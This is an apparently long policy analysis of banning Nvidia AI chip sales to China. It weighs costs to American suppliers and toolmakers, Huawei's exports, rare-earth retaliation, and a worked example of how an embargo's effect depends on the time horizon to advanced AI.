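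Nvidia also has a commercial reason to put other customers first. Its Hopper sales to China earned lower margins than the rest of its business, probably in part because of the 25% charge.

When parts are scarce, a ban costs Nvidia less revenue, and its sales to China delay American buyers' orders. If parts become plentiful, Nvidia will lose more from a ban, but its sales to China will no longer delay other customers' orders. An opponent of the embargo therefore can't consistently claim that a ban would cost Nvidia a lot of revenue and that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders in the same year.

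### What happened to other American suppliers

The best evidence on what export controls cost suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They collected the dates when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List or one of two similar lists, then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to those organisations.

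The share-price analysis covers 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 American suppliers. Over the following 20 days, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than the estimate of how they would have moved without the news. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all of them together about $130 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues also compared the suppliers with similar-sized companies in the same industries that sold to China but had no listed customers. After a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Their capital spending didn't change significantly. In the three years after a listing, they didn't replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also dropped some Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would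 resell the goods.

The estimated losses in suppliers' accounts may be exaggerated because the main estimates leave out 17 cases in which a customer's later listing hurt the supplier's shares more than its first. Crosignani and colleagues report that including these cases gives similar but less precise results.

The findings don't apply well to Nvidia today. These suppliers lost revenue because they couldn't find other buyers, whereas Nvidia has more buyers than it can supply. The study is a better guide to what a ban would cost Nvidia in a slump. A listing also differs from a performance threshold in that it stops sales of many products to one customer rather than a few products to a whole country. The study doesn't measure research spending.

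CSIS's *Collateral Damage* uses the study to argue that lost sales undermine economies of scale. American chip companies spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022, and the more chips they sell, the less of that cost each chip has to cover. This is a real concern for companies that run their own factories, such as Intel and Micron. Nvidia has no factories, and although it has large design costs to spread, it is already selling as many chips as its suppliers can make.

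### Huawei's sales abroad

Nvidia would lose ground outside China if developers elsewhere followed Chinese developers away from CUDA, but there is little sign of that yet. The leading Chinese open models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all run on Nvidia's chips, so a company in Brazil can use one without Huawei hardware. Nvidia's more immediate competition comes from the chips that American cloud companies design for themselves. In November an analyst asked Colette Kress, Nvidia's CFO, whether the company would accept lower margins to compete with those chips, and she avoided the question.

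Huawei has few chips to sell abroad. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that it couldn't meet demand in China and had no plan to expand internationally "in a fully-fledged way" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). He said Huawei supplies small volumes to some unnamed countries where demand is strong. Its systems also use far more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, which makes them less attractive to anyone who can buy American chips.

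Malaysia is the most prominent possible customer. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that the Malaysian government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. It would be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival offer.

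If Malaysia spent the whole budget on Huawei 910C chips at the recent Chinese price of 110,000 yuan each, it would get about 30,000, at most 3% of the number Huawei probably makes in a year. Such a deal would matter mainly as an example to other governments.

For now, an embargo would probably delay Huawei's exports. Chinese companies that couldn't buy H200s would want more of Huawei's chips, which would leave fewer for Malaysia or Egypt. The effect would reverse if Huawei used the extra profits to expand and eventually made more chips than China needed.

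### Customers who avoid American parts

Critics often cite what happened to American satellite makers. After investigations into whether two of them had helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons from 1999. American companies then needed a State Department licence to sell satellites and many satellite parts to any country, including allies. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began offering satellites without restricted American parts, and customers launched some of them on Chinese rockets. American makers lost market share, though European rivals would probably have taken some of it anyway. Congress cleared the way for looser rules in 2013.

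The satellite precedent shows the risk of controls that apply to everyone, but a ban on AI chip sales to China doesn't require a German company to get a licence. European companies could also already build good satellites, whereas no company sells AI chips as good as Nvidia's that are made without any American technology, and even TSMC relies on American tools.

The November 2026 rule is closer to the satellite case, because it requires licences for customers in five countries that aren't American adversaries. Within weeks, Nvidia had stopped Dell and other server makers from shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. A cloud executive said nobody knew how to apply for the new licence needed to keep serving Chinese companies, and described "sheer chaos in the region".

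These customers had already seen the rules change repeatedly. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that companies in Singapore had been able to buy advanced chips without a licence for more than two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, and in May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the requirement.

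Nvidia will also require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report its chips' locations for US government audits. Some governments may prefer a supplier without this requirement. ITIF argues that this kind of uncertainty pushes foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. However, most customers who want to switch will have to wait until Huawei has chips to spare.

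A threshold doesn't avoid this cost, because it too depends on controls in the countries through which Blackwells reach Chinese companies.

### Toolmakers

Chipmaking equipment companies have much more to lose than Nvidia. China provides about 20% of ASML's revenue, while Nvidia got only 2% of its data-centre revenue there even in its best recent quarter. ASML is Dutch, but American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research also sell a great deal in China.

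The New York Fed study applies better to American toolmakers. Crosignani and colleagues found that when American suppliers lost listed Chinese customers, foreign companies that served those customers earned more, especially companies in countries allied with the United States. They give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted exports. If Washington restricts only American toolmakers, they lose sales and China still gets many of the tools.

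The MATCH Act is meant to prevent this by extending the restrictions to allied companies, but it would bring back the satellite problem. The US has legal authority over a Dutch or Japanese machine partly because it contains American technology, so the manufacturer would have a reason to remove that technology. ASML couldn't do so soon, because it makes its machines' light sources in California. Makers of simpler tools might find it easier.

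CSIS notes that when toolmakers sell less in China, they also learn less about its chip industry. That makes it harder for Washington to estimate how many chips China can produce, and a compute ratio cap depends on that estimate.

These losses are an argument against equipment controls, which most supporters of chip sales also want. They are a reason to prefer a threshold only over the widest form of embargo, which would restrict equipment more strictly than the threshold's supporters would accept.

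### Retaliation through rare earths

China can also respond to American controls by hurting industries unrelated to AI. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other machines. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Some carmakers had to stop production for lack of magnets.

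At the end of September 2025, Washington extended its export controls to companies at least half-owned by organisations on the Entity List. Ten days later, Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls. They covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of materials for making advanced chips. Beijing's threat led Washington to suspend its new rule for a year after Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and Beijing suspended its new controls for the same period.

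In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted memory and more chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals with electronic and military uses, though neither round of rare-earth controls was a response to a limit on AI chips. Beijing has also objected to the November 2026 rule on rented chips. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry indicated it could retaliate, and The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* cites analysts who said this could damage a fragile trade truce.

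A ban on the H200 alone would give Beijing little reason to retaliate, because it has kept most of those chips out itself. Cutting off rented chips and chipmaking tools would hurt China much more, so a broader embargo carries a greater risk of retaliation. But keeping a threshold for chip sales doesn't remove that risk. Washington introduced the November rule while it was still licensing H200s, and the MATCH Act would restrict tools whether or not H200 sales resumed.

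## How the answer depends on the time horizon

A ban on chip sales starts to reduce China's computing power within months, but any boost it gives to Chinese factories takes years to appear. It is uncertain from the evidence whether that boost would happen. If it did, China would have less computing power at first and perhaps more later. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from early 2025, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expected the restrictions to help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term".

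### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose China makes 1 unit of computing power in year 0. If the United States allows sales, China imports another 2 units every year and its own output grows 60% a year. Under an embargo it imports nothing, but its output grows 80% a year. China's supply in year t is then:

- with sales: 1.6^t + 2
- under an embargo: 1.8^t

| Year | Supply with sales | Supply under embargo | Total so far with sales | Total so far under embargo |
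|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 25.8 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 18.9 | 38.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 57.1 | 75.3 |

Annual supply is lower under the embargo until year 4. Cumulative supply doesn't catch up until year 5 because China has to make up the earlier shortfall. At the end of year 3, China has 31% less computing power than it would have had with sales, but by the end of year 6 it has 32% more.

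The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the first year in which China has more under the embargo.

| Version of the example | Annual supply | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| Embargo raises growth to 70%, not 80% | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| Embargo raises growth to 65% | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Embargo adds nothing to growth | Never | Never |
| Extra growth starts only after year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
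| Each chip lasts three years (total counts chips still in use) | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Imports also grow 60% a year | Year 10 | Year 11 |

If the embargo adds half as much growth to Chinese output, China's supply under the embargo overtakes its supply under thresholds only a year later. Imports under thresholds stay at 2 units while Chinese output compounds, so by year 5 imports make up 16% of supply, and even slightly faster growth in domestic output outweighs their loss. If the embargo adds nothing to domestic growth, it always leaves China with a smaller supply than thresholds would.

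The crossing comes sooner when chips wear out, because the chips China imported in the first years drop out of the total. It comes later if the extra growth is delayed, and some delay is likely because new factories take time to build. In the discussion under *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter says a factory takes two to three years to build in Taiwan. The post's author counts five years from the announcement of TSMC's first Arizona factory to its first chips.

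Letting imports grow makes more difference than any other change except removing the extra growth altogether. A compute ratio cap and a limit set as a share of American sales both let China's imports grow as American computing power grows. An embargo would keep China's supply below the level under a fixed quota for some time, and below the level under either of these policies for much longer.

Actual sales have been far smaller than in the example. Nvidia's deliveries in 2026 were less than a tenth of Huawei's output, or under 0.1 units in the example's terms. If imports were that small and the embargo still produced the same extra growth, China would have more under the embargo from year 1. But blocking so few imports is unlikely to add 20 percentage points to growth, especially while Beijing is already protecting Huawei's market. The extra growth also requires tools and memory, so controls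 on those could remove most of it.

### Superintelligence soon, or a plateau?

Whether an embargo's early effect or its later one matters more depends on when AI becomes decisive. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, ask three questions about the future:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, which far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or plateau for a long time?
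- Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate what others build?

The answers combine into eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman draw different conclusions about export controls:

| AI progress | Copying | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Tighten at every layer, as far as enforcement allows |
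| Superintelligence | Easy | Useful for buying time, but useless if China has good chips of its own |
| Plateau | Hard | Still valuable for slowing China |
| Plateau | Easy | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) replied in February that a chip blockade made sense if a delay of a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first. But it argued that scaling, the practice of improving models by adding data and computing power, seemed to have "hit a wall", and that models were becoming commodities. In that case, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of a huge market and leave it to Chinese chips.

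This reply gives the first question too much weight. In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, a plateau weakens the case for controls much more if breakthroughs are also easy to copy. Brookings offers some evidence that they are, citing capable Chinese models, including one from Zhipu (Z.ai) that it says relied entirely on Chinese chips. That evidence is a better argument for loosening the controls than the supposed plateau.

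In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the competition with China "has no end date", but he opposes relaxing limits on advanced chips. He can hold both views because he rejects the claim that the controls backfired, noting that Beijing had made chips a top priority before the controls existed. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* agrees, and adds that the controls forced Chinese companies to adopt inferior alternatives at a critical time. If that is right, the "never" row of the table applies, and the embargo leaves China with less over any period.

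#### The pace of progress in 2026

Brookings' premise of a plateau has not held up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

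METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Chips remain just as important, because the AI models that help with research also run on chips, and a lab with more chips can run more of these models.

How soon this might lead to superintelligence is much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That falls within the period when, in the worked example, an embargo cuts China's supply most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI performs far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap widened between June and October. Both could be right about what they measure, since AI can speed up a lab's research while failing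 at long, messy projects. The evidence from 2026 makes a short horizon more plausible than when Brookings wrote, but it doesn't establish a date.

#### From capability to power

Even very capable AI may take time to change the balance of power between countries, argues Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, he argues, the benefits of chip controls shrink and the risk that they speed up China's chip industry matters more.

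Ding was answering Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that a military could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks that tighter controls, together with action against distillation, could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrict, and Ding points out that its chief executive had earlier forecast such AI for 2026 or 2027. The slipped forecast is a reason for doubt, but none of Ding's historical cases involves a technology that could help to install itself. He accepts that AI might differ in this way but still expects organisations to adapt slowly.

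Michael Horowitz, one of three experts CFR consulted on the H200 decision, expects commercial competition to be long but thinks military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe Xi Jinping wants China to be capable by 2027 of invading Taiwan. Someone who worries mainly about a war in the next few years should care about China's computing power in the first rows of the table, even if AI takes decades to transform the economy.

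Contrary to the usual view, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls may slow China more by 2030 than they do now. It says China can already get enough chips for one lab to match a large American training run of about 100,000 chips, so the controls do little to stop its best lab today. By 2030, though, a single frontier model might need millions of chips, more than China could get from smuggling, older imports and its own factories.

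An embargo could speed up the growth of China's chip industry, but how much that matters depends on how fast training runs grow. They have grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, by the estimate McGuire cites. If that continued, Chinese chip output would fall far behind whether it grew 60% or 80% a year, so the extra growth from an embargo would hardly help China. If training runs stopped growing, a larger Chinese chip industry would matter much more.

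### What the example leaves out

The example treats a unit of computing power in year 5 as equal to one in year 0. People who care about the American lead should instead measure China's gains and losses as a share of American supply, which is also growing. If American supply doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large by year 5. The embargo reduces China's supply by 2 units in year 0 and increases it by 6.4 in year 5, so as a share of American supply, the gain is only a tenth of the loss. On this measure, an embargo can be worthwhile even if China eventually makes more chips because of it.

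Early computing power may also be worth more because its benefits compound. Anthropic argues that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. This effect would grow as AI models do more of the research. How long the benefits last depends on the answer to Sullivan and Feldman's second question. If Chinese labs can copy American algorithms within months, an early advantage fades and the number of chips China has later matters more.

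Imported chips might also help China make better chips of its own. Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten semiconductor research and development, and a commenter on the forum post makes a similar point about chip-design tools. Sales would then raise the growth rate of China's chip production as well as its chip supply. If sales raised that growth rate by the same 20 percentage points as an embargo, China would always have a smaller supply under the embargo. The effect is probably smaller than that for now, because China has more trouble manufacturing chips than designing them, and its engineers can already use AI without new imports.

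#### Changing course

The United States could change its policy over time. It could withhold chips during the years it considers most dangerous and sell them later, or sell now and stop if superintelligence looks close. Sullivan and Feldman recommend asking which policies Washington could reverse if its forecast proved wrong. ICLE likewise favours flexible controls with regular reviews.

Neither an embargo nor a policy of selling is fully reversible. Chips already sold stay in China until they wear out, and factories built during an embargo keep running after it ends. Suppose Washington bans sales through year 3 of the example, then resumes them, and Chinese growth falls back to 60%. In year 6, China gets 25.9 units, compared with 34.0 under a continuing embargo and 18.8 if sales had never stopped.

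Frequent changes cause their own problems. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another expert CFR consulted, argues that each retreat teaches Beijing that Washington will back down, which weakens later controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that inconsistent American policies leave companies elsewhere in the supply chain unable to plan.

An embargo might add less to China's later chip output if companies expected it to be temporary, because they would have less reason to invest in replacements. After four years of policy reversals, they have little reason to believe that any American ban or offer to sell chips will last as long as Washington says.
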